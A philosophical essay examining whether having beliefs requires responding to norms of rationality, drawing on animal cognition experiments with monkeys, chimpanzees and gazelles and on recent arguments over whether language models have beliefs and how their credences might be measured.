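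Adina Roskies argues that Davidson's argument fails however we understand "the concept of belief". We can illustrate the difficulty with a standard test for young children, in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it to another while he is out. Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look for the chocolate where it is now, so they don't seem to have an adult's understanding of false belief, but they surely have beliefs about chocolate. If Davidson meant the adult concept, then, believers don't need it. If he meant only a rough sense that things may not turn out as expected, animals may have it without language. Roskies concludes that his premises are all true only if "the concept of belief" changes its meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

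### Correcting a mistake without thinking about beliefs

In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez agrees with Davidson that a creature needs language to think about its own thoughts, because it can examine only thoughts that it has put into words. But he denies that it must think about its thoughts to have them.

Hans-Johann Glock also allows that animals have simple thoughts, though he warns that our words for beliefs have connections that go beyond anything an animal does. As Geert Keil explains, Glock thinks that animals can act for reasons too, if we understand reasons in an "objectivist" way, as facts about the world and not states of mind. On this view, the snake is a dog's reason for running from it, even if the dog has no idea what a reason is. Glock denies that animals think of reasons *as* reasons, but Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, argues that, by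 Glock's own criteria for having a concept, they can.

Susan Hurley argued in 2003 that an animal's reasons can be its own only if the animal can make mistakes. This is a weaker requirement than Davidson's, because an animal can be mistaken without understanding that it could be. She also thought that an animal might be rational in one setting and unable to carry its reasoning over to another. A chimpanzee called Sheba showed this pattern in an experiment by Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson. They offered her two dishes of sweets and gave away whichever one she pointed at, leaving her with the other. She kept pointing at the larger dish and so kept getting the smaller one. When they replaced the sweets with numerals, which she had already learnt, she pointed at the smaller number and got the larger share. When they brought back the sweets, she pointed at the larger dish again.

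Sheba resembles the unmoved system in one way, since she seems to have known how to get more sweets but did not act on that knowledge when she could see them. The change to numerals gave her no new information about the rule, so the sight of the sweets had probably kept her from using an ability she already had.

In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) imagine a thirsty gazelle at a waterhole. It looks around, sees no predators, and comes to believe that it is safe to drink. Then it hears a rustle in the bushes, changes its mind and runs. To do this, the gazelle needs only to be sensitive to its evidence and doesn't have to think about how good that evidence is. They call this *unreflective* responsiveness, as opposed to *reflective* responsiveness, which requires the animal to identify something as evidence and assess it.

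Butterfill imagines someone who uses a map to get around a city, and would throw away one that kept leading her astray, but has no idea that maps work by representing places. She can tell good maps from bad ones without being able to say what makes them good. Butterfill compares her to a creature that keeps track of other creatures' beliefs without understanding truth. An animal such as the gazelle might treat its own beliefs in the same way, dropping those that lead it astray.

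The gazelle revises, but it can't state a norm, spot another animal's breach or pick out its own, so it would seem to share a cell with the retrained system in the table of recognition against revision. But the retrained system needed many sentences about the empty drawer before it changed, and it went on contradicting itself about the envelope. The gazelle needs one rustle, and would presumably react to a growl or a strange smell as well. For the gazelle, the rustle counts against staying where it is, which is close to the fourth grade of recognition, treating a breach as a reason to change. If we count that as recognition, the gazelle belongs with the correcting system, even though it has none of the other three grades.

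Some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard and John McDowell, would say that the gazelle isn't really responding to evidence. As Melis and Blakey describe their view in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (2025), a belief is rational only if the believer can step back and ask whether she has good reasons for it. Melis and Blakey answer that adults often revise their beliefs without doing this. Someone who expects tomatoes in the pantry and finds none just stops believing that they are there. Korsgaard and McDowell can accept this, because an adult *could* ask the question afterwards. But their condition is on rational belief. It would rule out belief altogether only if having beliefs required being rational in this demanding sense, and the argument from interpretation doesn't support so strong a requirement.

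### Monkeys that decline a test

Davidson's opponents could also argue that some animals keep track of whether they might be wrong. In the 1990s J. David Smith and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to use a joystick to classify a box on a screen as dense (2,950 lit pixels) or sparse (fewer). A right answer earned food and a wrong one brought a delay. The monkeys could also choose a star to skip to an easier trial. They chose it mostly for boxes near the boundary between dense and sparse, where they made the most mistakes, and human volunteers did much the same.

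Simple learning could explain why the monkeys seemed to know when they were unsure. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the monkey, a wrong answer −1, and skipping 0.2. If the monkey is right with probability *p* about boxes of a given density, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average. This is more than 0.2 only if *p* is above 0.6. A monkey that has learnt from experience what answering is usually worth at each density will therefore skip whenever its accuracy is below 60%, without having to register that it is uncertain.

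Robert Hampton designed an experiment in 2001 to avoid this problem. Two rhesus monkeys each saw an image, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test. They chose before the test appeared, so they couldn't have been reacting to a difficult display. In the test they had to pick the image out of four. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining the test earned a less attractive pellet. On about a third of trials, Hampton made them take the test. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on those they had to take. When he showed them no image to remember, they declined much more often.

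Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that these results don't require thoughts about thoughts. On his account, a monkey with a faint memory has only a weak belief about which image it saw, so it has little motivation to gamble on the peanut. Smith and colleagues had tried to rule out simple learning by delaying the feedback until the end of each block of four trials and presenting it out of order, so that a monkey couldn't tell which feedback belonged to which answer. At least one monkey still skipped the hard trials. Mike Le Pelley replied in 2012 that a simple model of learning from reward could reproduce this behaviour. In 2013 Smith's group found that giving monkeys a second memory task at the same time disrupted their use of the "uncertain" response more than their ordinary answers. This suggests that skipping takes some working memory, which is hard to explain if it is only a habit.

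Carruthers denies that the monkeys think about their beliefs, but he still explains their choices by beliefs of different strengths. His denial counts against their having beliefs only if Davidson is right that believers need the concept of belief. Le Pelley's model is a bigger threat to the claim that the monkeys have beliefs, because it explains their choices by learnt values rather than beliefs. But it was built to explain when monkeys skip a trial, not the rest of their behaviour.

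### Chimpanzees weigh the evidence

In October 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published five experiments in *Science* on whether chimpanzees revise their beliefs rationally. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*, they worked with groups of 15 to 23 animals at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In the first experiment, they hid food in one of two boxes and gave each chimpanzee a clue favouring one box. The chimpanzee chose a box, got a clue favouring the other, and chose again. The clues were either strong evidence (seeing the food) or weak evidence (hearing something rattle).

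Suppose that seeing food in a box makes the odds 20 to 1 that it is there, and hearing a rattle makes them 3 to 1. A rational chimpanzee that sees food on the left and then hears a rattle on the right should stay with the left box, which is still the better choice by 20 to 3. If it hears a rattle on the left and then sees food on the right, it should switch, because the right box is now better by 20 to 3. An animal that always followed the latest clue would switch in both cases, and one that always stuck to its first choice would switch in neither.

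The chimpanzees switched more often when the first clue was the weak one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, gives figures for what seem to be the first two *Science* experiments, each with 15 chimpanzees. In both experiments, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a thousand tries if the order of the clues made no difference.

A chimpanzee could pass this test just by preferring any box in which it had seen food. Engelmann said in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* that an animal can revise its beliefs "without really thinking about the evidence". The third experiment therefore used three boxes, with strong evidence of food in one, weak evidence in another and none in the last. Before the chimpanzee could choose, the researchers removed the box with the strong evidence. Chimpanzees tended to pick the box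 with the weak evidence, so they had kept track of it even when there was a better option. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes the fourth experiment, which compared new evidence with evidence that only repeated what the chimpanzee already had. New evidence was more likely to change its choice.

The fifth experiment tested *undermining defeaters*, which are reasons to stop trusting a piece of evidence. Melis and Monsó had proposed these as the best test of reflection, since an animal seems to need a thought about its evidence to respond to one. A chimpanzee heard a rattle and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In a visual version, the chimpanzee thought it saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed either a screen with a picture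 of an apple on it or a completely clear one. According to the abstract, the 22 chimpanzees switched significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen, and the effect was about the same in both versions.

In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Engelmann said it is very hard to explain this behaviour without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who wasn't involved in the study, agreed but took no position on what the animals' reflection contains, since they might think mainly in pictures. Brian Hare said the chimpanzees "knocked it out of the park".

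The stone case has a simpler explanation, though. The chimpanzee may think that the noise came from the stone, and so that there is no longer any sign of food in the box. These thoughts are about a stone, a noise and some food, not about evidence. The leaf case shows that the chimpanzee understands what could have made the noise, but not that it thinks of the noise *as* evidence. On this simpler explanation, the chimpanzee still does a good deal of reasoning and has beliefs about what is in the box.

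Other animals have done less well when they had to work out that a source was unreliable. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person always indicated the screen that hid a reward, while another was right only half the time. Both people changed the action they used to indicate a screen, to test whether the subjects would distrust the unreliable person without having to learn about each new action separately. None of the groups followed the reliable person more than the unreliable one, although they followed both less in later trials. The researchers had expected all three groups to succeed. Nobody would conclude from this result that two-year-olds have no beliefs, so failing the test is no evidence that dogs and pigs lack them.

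### What the chimpanzees can do and the Tortoise can't

These experiments can't prove to a determined sceptic that animals have beliefs. As Melis and Monsó point out, comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, assume that animals have beliefs and have run no studies to test this. But an interpreter could easily explain why a chimpanzee reaches for the left box, and why it changes its mind when it sees the stone, by saying where it thinks the food is. To deny that it thinks anything, Davidson needs his separate argument about the concept of error, and he had no proof of that argument's last step. So we have good reason to credit an animal with beliefs even if it can't state any norm.

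Revision alone isn't enough for belief, since even a caterpillar changes direction when someone moves the lamp. The chimpanzees differ because their choices serve their aim of getting food and depend on how strong a clue is, whether it adds anything new and what could have produced it. If this combination is enough, a believer doesn't need to reflect, and the chimpanzees have beliefs even if the simpler explanation of the stone is correct.

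Even if a creature can have beliefs without being able to state a norm, stating one without revising could still be some evidence of belief. Suppose a chimpanzee has learnt to sign "a box can't be both empty and full" but has lost the ability to revise. It looks into an empty box, signs that the box is empty, and keeps reaching in for food, whatever we show it. We could no longer tell where it thinks the food is. Its signing would give us some evidence about what it thinks, but much less than an ordinary chimpanzee's behaviour does. If it failed only when it could see sweets, as Sheba did, we could still tell what it believed from its behaviour elsewhere.

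Nearly all this evidence concerns norms of correspondence. The gazelle and the chimpanzees change their minds because they learn something new about the world, so they need never hold two conflicting beliefs. Melis and Blakey say that by "rationality" they mean responding to evidence, rather than having attitudes that fit together.

An experiment by Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues (2022), which Melis and Monsó discuss, comes closer to testing coherence. Great apes looked through windows into two boxes and chose the one that seemed to hold the larger reward. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show a second window, where a lens could make the reward look bigger or smaller than before. The two views could therefore conflict, and the apes had no indication of which to trust. They could look in from above before making a final choice, and they did so significantly more often when the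 views had conflicted. The conflict was between two pieces of evidence and may never have become one between settled beliefs. Still, the apes responded sensibly by looking again before they chose, which the unmoved system never does in the drawer example.

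## Do failures of rationality show that language models have no beliefs?

Unlike the apes that looked into the boxes a second time, language models can state norms of coherence and explain them fluently, but they sometimes contradict themselves and make things up. Some philosophers conclude from such failures that models don't think at all, and others reply that people fail too. Millière (2026) traces disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Here the disagreement is about whether a thinker must reason well most of the time or only has to reason, even if badly.

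### Evidence about words

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue from two premises:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.

It follows that language models don't think, because a model that did would be both rational and not rational. Both premises are conditional, so neither assumes that models think. The conclusion is about thinking, and a system might in principle have beliefs without ever reasoning from them. But a belief that never combined with or led to another would be very odd, so anyone who accepts the conclusion will probably also deny that models have beliefs.

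As Gottlieb and colleagues report the argument, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with. If Ana believes that the key is in the drawer or in her coat, and that it isn't in her coat, her beliefs entail that it is in the drawer. If she believes only that Ben put it in the drawer an hour ago, her belief confirms that it is there but doesn't entail it.

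Stoljar and Zhang think that a model's inferences would be incorrect because its evidence concerns words and not the world. If a model has any beliefs, they are about statistical patterns in text, for example that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is". If it concludes that Paris is the capital of France, it has gone from a belief about words to a belief about a city. Philosophers call this a confusion of use and mention. We *mention* the word "Paris" when we say that it has five letters, and *use* it when we say that Paris has a mayor. A thinker who constantly confused the two would seldom infer correctly.

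Facts about words can be evidence about the world. Suppose Ana thinks Paris and Lyon are equally likely to be the capital of France, and that people are nine times as likely to write "the capital of France is Paris" if it is true as if it is false. If she reads that sentence, she should raise her odds on Paris to 9 to 1. Unlike someone who knows only which marks tend to follow which, she can do this because she knows what the sentence means and that people mostly write what they believe.

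So the claim that models infer incorrectly seems to depend on whether they understand the words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. Stoljar and Zhang present their argument as different, but without something like Bender and Koller's conclusion, it is hard to see how they could defend their claim that all of a model's evidence concerns words. That claim is even harder to defend for the many models now trained on images as well as text.

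Perhaps a model's conclusions are about words too. It might infer the next word from a pattern in past text, and that could be an excellent inference. Stoljar and Zhang think this gives little support to the view that ChatGPT understands the world. But it would undermine the argument as stated, because a model that reasoned well about words would be a rational thinker. It would have beliefs about what usually follows "the key is in the", though it would have none about the key.

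The other premise, that models are rational if they think, belongs to a long tradition that includes Davidson. Stoljar and Zhang don't regard it as a necessary truth, and they allow for the mistakes that people make about Linda the bank teller. They support the premise by imagining an individual that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that this individual doesn't think than that it thinks but is extremely irrational.

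This case doesn't quite support the premise. Stoljar and Zhang define a rational thinker as one that gets *most* of its inferences right, but the individual they imagine gets *none* right. Someone who infers correctly three times in ten isn't rational by this definition either, and the example gives no reason to doubt that she thinks. They could repair the argument by counting a thinker as rational if it *sometimes* infers correctly. That would make it easier to accept that all thinkers are rational, but harder to show that models aren't, since one correct inference about the world would be enough to make a model rational.

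### Bad inferences are still inferences

Gottlieb and colleagues deny that models must be rational if they think. They argue that irrationality actually implies thinking:

1. If someone is being irrational, she is making incorrect inferences.
2. If she is making incorrect inferences, she is making inferences.
3. If she is making inferences, she is thinking.

Stoljar and Zhang accept that irrational people make incorrect inferences and that inferring is a kind of thinking. So the only step left to defend is that an incorrect inference is an inference. A maths teacher who finds a mistake in a pupil's reasoning doesn't conclude that the pupil wasn't reasoning. Gottlieb and colleagues also argue that the step holds on three very different theories of inference:

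- Someone can meet Boghossian's taking condition and be mistaken. If her premises don't support her conclusion, she has still taken them to, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing the stick.
- For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, an inference follows a rule built into the mind, and the rule may be a bad one. "If it's a key, it's metal; it's metal; so it's a key" is a fallacy, but a mind could follow that pattern as strictly as any valid one.
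- Cameron Buckner thinks that inference is a refined form of association, in which an animal judges that its present situation resembles earlier ones. Some lions have learnt that they can safely attack a giraffe when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. If a storm has left the sand slightly too shallow and a lioness can't see the difference, she makes the usual judgement and gets a kick in the head.

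All three theories support the claim that any given inference can be bad, but it doesn't follow that every inference a creature makes could be bad. Any runner in a race can finish behind someone else, but they can't all do so. Stoljar and Zhang could therefore accept that irrationality implies thinking and add that a system which never infers correctly isn't irrational, because it isn't inferring. Their premise is only that models are not rational, which is also true of things that make no inferences, such as toasters.

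Gottlieb and colleagues are aware of this and argue that models are arational (not subject to standards of reasoning) rather than irrational. Their reply shows that we can't infer that a system doesn't think merely because it reasons badly, but it doesn't show that models reason.

Whether a mind could reason *only* badly depends on what makes something a thought. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, a creature whose only rule of inference was the fallacy about the metal key would have thoughts, because the right kind of process would take it from one state to the next. Davidson's interpreter would have little chance of working out what any of the creature's states was about, and would conclude that it had no thoughts.

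### A rule that a mind seldom follows

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a step from one thought to another as an inference if it meets three conditions. Both thoughts must have parts arranged rather like the words in a sentence. A rule built into the mind must link thoughts structured like the first to thoughts structured like the second. For example, a rule might lead from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G", whatever X, F and G are. Finally, nothing else may intervene to cause the step.

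Having such a rule is different from following it, since tiredness or lack of memory can get in the way. A mind that carries out each step of an argument correctly 80% of the time will get through ten steps without a mistake only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). An observer who saw only its final answers might decide that it couldn't reason at all. A system could also give the right conclusion nearly every time without having the rule, perhaps because it had memorised the conclusions.

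Gottlieb and colleagues use this distinction in a second version of their reply. They argue that if a model's mistakes are failures to apply a rule, the model must already have that rule. It can therefore infer, and anything that can infer can think. However, a wrong answer looks the same whether the model misapplied a rule or never had one. To tell the difference, we would need the test for a masked capacity.

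The unmoved system might have a rule for restoring coherence that something keeps it from applying. Then its record would tell us little about its capacities. But it might instead have good rules of inference and no rule for giving up beliefs. Suppose it believes all of the following:

- The key is in the drawer.
- If the key is in the drawer, the drawer is not empty.
- The drawer is empty.

The system applies its rule to the first two beliefs and correctly infers that the drawer is not empty. This inference adds a belief without removing any, so the system now believes both a claim and its denial. Logic alone doesn't tell it which belief to drop. A mind could therefore follow its rules of inference perfectly and still not respond to norms of coherence. Such a mind would be a properly functioning thinker by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, but by Cherniak's standard of minimal rationality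 it would have no beliefs if it never repaired any inconsistency.

Whether language models have built-in rules of this sort is partly an empirical question. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, don't use placeholders like X that can stand for anything in a rule, and have limited success at recombining familiar parts. The main results date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. Gottlieb and colleagues don't rely on them, because even if a model had thoughts structured like sentences, it might move between them by association, as one line of a song brings the next to mind.

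### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues believe that if models think at all, they do so by associating ideas. An association between Paris and France makes the thought of one bring up the thought of the other, but it is not a judgement about either. Someone who associates lawyers with dishonesty may think of one whenever she thinks of the other, without judging that lawyers are dishonest.

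Their test for association is the one that separated the retrained system from the correcting one. A step between thoughts is probably associative if reasons can't change it directly and only extinction (exposure to one thing without the other) or counterconditioning (pairing it with something of the opposite value) can. The word "directly" excludes interventions like brain surgery, which could disrupt either kind of step. Gottlieb and colleagues consider four ways to change a model's output.

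In pre-training, a model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its errors. Suppose a model's only training text is Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It will always follow "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers continue the training on Wikipedia, where "furiously" hardly ever follows "sleep", it will come to predict "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this further pre-training as extinction.

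Developers then fine-tune the model. They have people score its answers, or use a second model trained to predict people's scores, and adjust the weights to raise the score. If the model has picked up the phrase "that's a stupid question" from internet forums, low scores will make it stop using it. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as counterconditioning. They suppose only that a low score discourages behaviour as an unpleasant experience would, not that it feels unpleasant to the model.

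*Sampling settings.* The temperature setting controls how often a model chooses a less likely word. Suppose that at temperature 1 it answers "France" 90% of the time and "Europe" 10%, odds of 9 to 1. At temperature *T* the odds become 9^(1/*T*), so at temperature 2 they fall to 3 to 1, and the model answers "Europe" a quarter of the time. Gottlieb and colleagues say that raising the temperature doesn't directly change the step from the question to the answer. They compare it to electrodes that make you think of food whenever you do a sum. The change may be even more superficial, because the network's scores for both words stay the same and only the method of choosing between them changes.

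*Conversation.* Here a user seems to be able to give a model a reason to change its answer, so this case needs more discussion.

The treatment of pre-training is open to question, because slow change through repetition doesn't show whether a system is associating or learning from evidence. Suppose the small model saw "sleep" 10 times before it was trained on Wikipedia, always followed by "furiously", and then 990 times followed by something else. Its estimate of the chance that "furiously" comes next should fall from 100% to 1%. That looks like the extinction of an association, but a careful statistician would reach the same figure from the same evidence.

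Training may also be more like building a mind than changing one. A child's genes and growth shape her brain without giving her reasons, but we don't infer from this that she can't respond to reasons. Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish the way a mind moves between thoughts from the mechanism that makes this possible, and they accept that a neural network need not have a purely associative mind. If training only builds the mechanism, their conclusion depends on what happens when someone talks to the trained model.

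### Can a conversation give a model a reason?

Gottlieb and colleagues admit that models appear to learn during a conversation. If a user writes that 1 goes to 3, 2 goes to 5 and 3 goes to 7, and asks where 4 goes, a model can answer 9. It seems to have worked out that the rule is *y* = 2*x* + 1. They grant that this doesn't look much like association. Their argument that it isn't a response to reasons goes roughly like this:

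1. A consideration changes someone's thinking rationally only if it is her reason for the change. (Health is a good reason to eat vegetables, but it isn't the reason of someone who eats them to please her parents.)
2. A consideration can be her reason only if she believes it.
3. If a model has beliefs, they are stored in its weights.
4. A conversation doesn't alter the weights.

Suppose a model thinks that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, and a user tells it that Baltimore isn't in Texas. That is a good reason for the model to change its mind. But by this argument, the model can't come to believe what the user said, so it can't change its mind for that reason.

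The claim that beliefs must be in the weights seems the weakest of the four. Gottlieb and colleagues count both standing beliefs and *occurrent judgements* as thoughts. An occurrent judgement is a thought, held in mind at the moment, that something is so. A driver who hears on the radio that a bridge is closed and turns round is acting on a judgement she has just made, whether or not she will remember it tomorrow. If that judgement can be her reason for turning round, it isn't clear why one couldn't be a model's reason for changing its answer.

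Models can keep such judgements in the text of the conversation and in the activity that the network computes from it. Both affect every later answer, and can do so for many thousands of words. If Gottlieb and colleagues insisted that a judgement doesn't count as a reason until it has become a stored belief, they would have to accept that a woman who had lost the ability to form lasting memories could never act for a reason she had just learnt.

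It also matters what we mean by "the model". Gottlieb and colleagues usually mean the underlying network rather than one of the many copies that run at the same time, and they hope that their argument doesn't depend on the choice. Suppose a million people are using the same model, and one of them tells it that her key is now in the drawer. It would be strange to say that the underlying network believes this, since the information appears in none of the other 999,999 conversations, but much less strange to say that the copy in her conversation believes it.

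A conversation can also prompt a model to use information already in its weights. If someone had pointed out the clash in Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway, he would have learnt nothing new about the town. Similarly, a model may have learnt in training that Baltimore is in Maryland. If it tells a user which state the city is in and then corrects itself about Texas, its reason could be a belief that was already in its weights. Norms of coherence often require only this kind of correction, because the believer has all the information she needs to see the clash.

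A further problem is that Gottlieb and colleagues meant their test to rest on observable behaviour. We can tell that nausea at the smell of lutefisk is an association, for example, because it persists after the person learns that the fish was poisoned. But the argument about weights implies that any model with fixed weights merely associates, even one that responds perfectly to every piece of evidence in every conversation.

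Gottlieb and colleagues could explain such a model's behaviour by saying that the user has given it a different starting point, from which a different step follows, and hasn't changed the original step from one thought to another. But reasons often work like this in people too. When Ana learns that a burglar has taken the key, she reasons from a new premise, which doesn't change how she would have reasoned without it.

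They also consider whether a conversation might affect a model rationally by redirecting its attention. (The mechanism a transformer uses to weigh the relevance of words to one another is also called "attention", but it may not be attention in the ordinary sense.) Following Susanna Siegel, they hold that attention can be judged rational or irrational only if the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when prejudice leads a recruiter to read only certain parts of a CV. We would therefore need to know whether models infer before calling their attention rational. This is a good reason not to treat attention as independent evidence of inference, but it isn't evidence against inference.

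A fairer test would vary what the user says and keep everything else the same. We could tell the model in one conversation that Baltimore isn't in Texas and in another that it isn't in Peru. If the model withdraws its answer only after the remark about Texas, the content of the remark matters, as it should if the remark is a reason. If any disagreement from the user has the same effect, the model is probably giving in to pressure.

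Even if models only associate, it doesn't follow that they have no beliefs, and Gottlieb and colleagues leave open whether they have any. That conclusion would need a further premise, such as Helton's view that a believer must be able to revise her beliefs rationally.

### Models that could not come under a norm

Hernandez Flowerman argues from mere constitutivism and normativism that the structure of language models makes them *incapable* of having beliefs or intentions. This is a stronger conclusion than that models reason badly, because if she is right, a model with the same structure would have no beliefs even if it never made a mistake.

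A system's structure could prevent it from having beliefs only by keeping it from standing in the right relation to the norm of belief, and that relation depends on the kind of norm. Chess, for example, has both rules and an aim. Someone who ignores all the rules about how the pieces move isn't playing chess, but someone who is always bad at pursuing checkmate still is. If the norm of belief is like the rules, a system must follow it at least roughly to have beliefs, but if it is like the aim, the system need only be the kind of thing that can have that aim.

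We can't infer a system's aims directly from the process that produced it. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, but human beliefs are still subject to the norm of truth if any beliefs are. So a critic can't show that models lack truth as an aim just by pointing out that their training rewards them for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Developers also fine-tune models partly for accuracy. A more promising argument would identify something that every believer must be able to do, such as drop a claim *because* it is false, and show that no network of this design could do it.

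The claim that constitutivism alone rules out beliefs in models is surprising. If the norm is only that a belief is correct when it is true, it would apply automatically to any beliefs a model had, so the norm alone gives no reason to deny that it has any. The argument must depend on what the constitutivist thinks makes a state a belief. Those who deny that belief has any norms, such as Papineau, can accept everything Hernandez Flowerman says and still hold that models have beliefs.

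### How much does a failure show?

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from simple observations, such as that it understands and answers questions, and argue from the connections between mental capacities that it must have others too. Most writers defend or deny particular capacities. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), the book is an exception because it defends a broad range of them, though it is neutral about whether models are conscious.

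Many arguments against machine minds treat poor performance as evidence that a capacity is missing, a mistake Cappelen and Dever call the *performance–existence fallacy*. A child may refuse to answer a question and burst into tears because her imaginary friend told her to, but nobody doubts that she has thoughts. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans have no minds because humans can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

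The same reasoning applies to the objection that models can't update their beliefs on evidence, which Cappelen and Dever discuss. People who refuse to change their minds still have beliefs, so a model's failure to update doesn't show that it has none. Cappelen and Dever also hold that models have evidence that justifies their beliefs. If so, Stoljar and Zhang are wrong to say that a model's evidence never supports its conclusions about the world.

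A bolder reply is what Cappelen and Dever call "ponens-ing a tollens". A critic argues that believers update and models don't, so models aren't believers. Someone already confident that models have beliefs can agree that believers update and conclude that models do too. Both arguments are valid, so which one to accept depends on whether we are surer that models have beliefs or that they fail to update. The reply will not convince anyone who doubts that a model really understands the questions it answers.

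Poor performance can still be evidence that a system has no beliefs, so calling the inference a fallacy goes too far. Suppose that systems with beliefs fail a certain test of updating 30% of the time, and systems without beliefs fail it 90% of the time. A failure is then three times as likely if the system has no beliefs, and a success is seven times as likely if it does have them (70% against 10%). One success and one failure together favour belief by 7 to 3, but five independent failures with no successes count against belief by 243 to 1.

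These figures are invented, but they show why tantrums don't make us doubt that children have beliefs. We have seen children succeed so often that a few failures hardly matter. A model's successes may be weaker evidence of belief, if it could have memorised the right answers and passed without having beliefs. Stoljar and Zhang would say that a model has no successes to count, because none of its conclusions about the world is a correct response to its evidence. Pointing out that people sometimes fail doesn't rebut that claim.

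Cappelen and Dever also reject arguments that a model is "just" autocomplete. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. This objection doesn't apply to Gottlieb and colleagues' claim that models only associate, because they offer a test for whether models do anything else instead of inferring the claim from the fact that models associate. They also count association as a way of thinking.

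### Which arguments depend on whether a model notices?

None of these philosophers frames the argument in terms of insensitivity and unresponsiveness, but their arguments depend on different failures.

| Argument | What has to be true of the model |
|---|---|
| Stoljar and Zhang: it gets most inferences wrong | Unresponsive to evidence in most cases |
| Stoljar and Zhang, repaired: it gets every inference about the world wrong | Unresponsive throughout, and insensitive too |
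| Gottlieb and colleagues: it only associates | Insensitive, unless its recognition is itself an association |
| Gottlieb and colleagues: its weights are fixed during a conversation | Neither |
| Hernandez Flowerman: its structure rules out beliefs | Neither |
| The argument from poor performance that Cappelen and Dever reject | Unresponsive, perhaps only sometimes |

The repaired version of Stoljar and Zhang's argument requires insensitivity because noticing a clash can itself be a correct inference. To see that "the key is in the drawer" conflicts with "the drawer is empty", a system has to know that a drawer with a key in it isn't empty, because the grammar of the sentences doesn't show the conflict. If the unmoved system works this out, it has reasoned correctly about drawers at least once, even if it keeps both answers. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that it has only learnt which sentences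 people treat as incompatible. That reply is less plausible if the system can find clashes between sentences unlike any in its training.

Genuine recognition would also count against the claim that models only associate. A model might answer "no" out of habit when asked whether two statements can both be true, but if it found the contradiction by working out what each statement implies, it would have made an inference. A model that could recognise its own contradictions in this way would therefore count against two of the arguments in the table, even if it never corrected those contradictions.

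## Do language models notice incoherence in their own answers, and do they repair it?

Researchers have tested whether language models can spot contradictions and whether their behaviour matches what they say, but have rarely tested both in the same model. To interpret the results, we need to know when a model's answers amount to incoherent beliefs, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

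### A credence from "yes" and "no"

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. These probabilities are about how a text continues, not whether a claim is true, so they aren't credences. Hofweber and colleagues connect them to credences by asking the model whether a claim is true and measuring the probability it gives to agreeing. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection.

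The probability of "yes" alone would be too low, because the model could also agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed", or could avoid the question. Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing with a claim *p*, which gives as(*p*), and of all the ways of disagreeing, which gives ds(*p*). They ignore every other reply. The model's credence in *p* is then:

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

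Suppose we ask a model whether the key is in the drawer. It gives 50% probability to "yes", 6% to other ways of agreeing, 20% to "no", 4% to other ways of disagreeing, and 20% to evasions such as "I can't see the drawer". Leaving out the evasions, its credence is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. Counting only "yes" and "no", which Hofweber and colleagues allow as an approximation, gives 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71.

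Now suppose we ask whether the key is *not* in the drawer, and the model gives 40% to agreeing and 40% to disagreeing. Its credence in that claim is 0.5, so its two credences add up to 1.2, as Ana's did. The definition is meant to allow this, because Hofweber and colleagues think that rationality requires the two credences to add up to 1, but that a believer can have credences without meeting that requirement.

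The method captures only what a model is disposed to say, so it would fail for a model that lies. It also has trouble with negative questions. In English, "no" in reply to "Is the key not in the drawer?" can mean that the key isn't there, so some apparent incoherence may come from the wording of the question.

### Which models ought to be coherent?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence apply to some models but not others. A model that has only been pre-trained has one task, to predict how texts continue. An internal state that helps with this serves its function even if it represents the world falsely. Because the training texts contradict one another, a model that has learnt them well may have to give contradictory answers.

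Fine-tuning can change this. Hofweber and colleagues say that if developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states acquire the further function of being true. Since the world contains no contradictions, states with that function ought to be consistent. A model could acquire the same function by being connected to a camera, or by training on texts that its developers chose because they were true, but not on texts that merely happened to be true.

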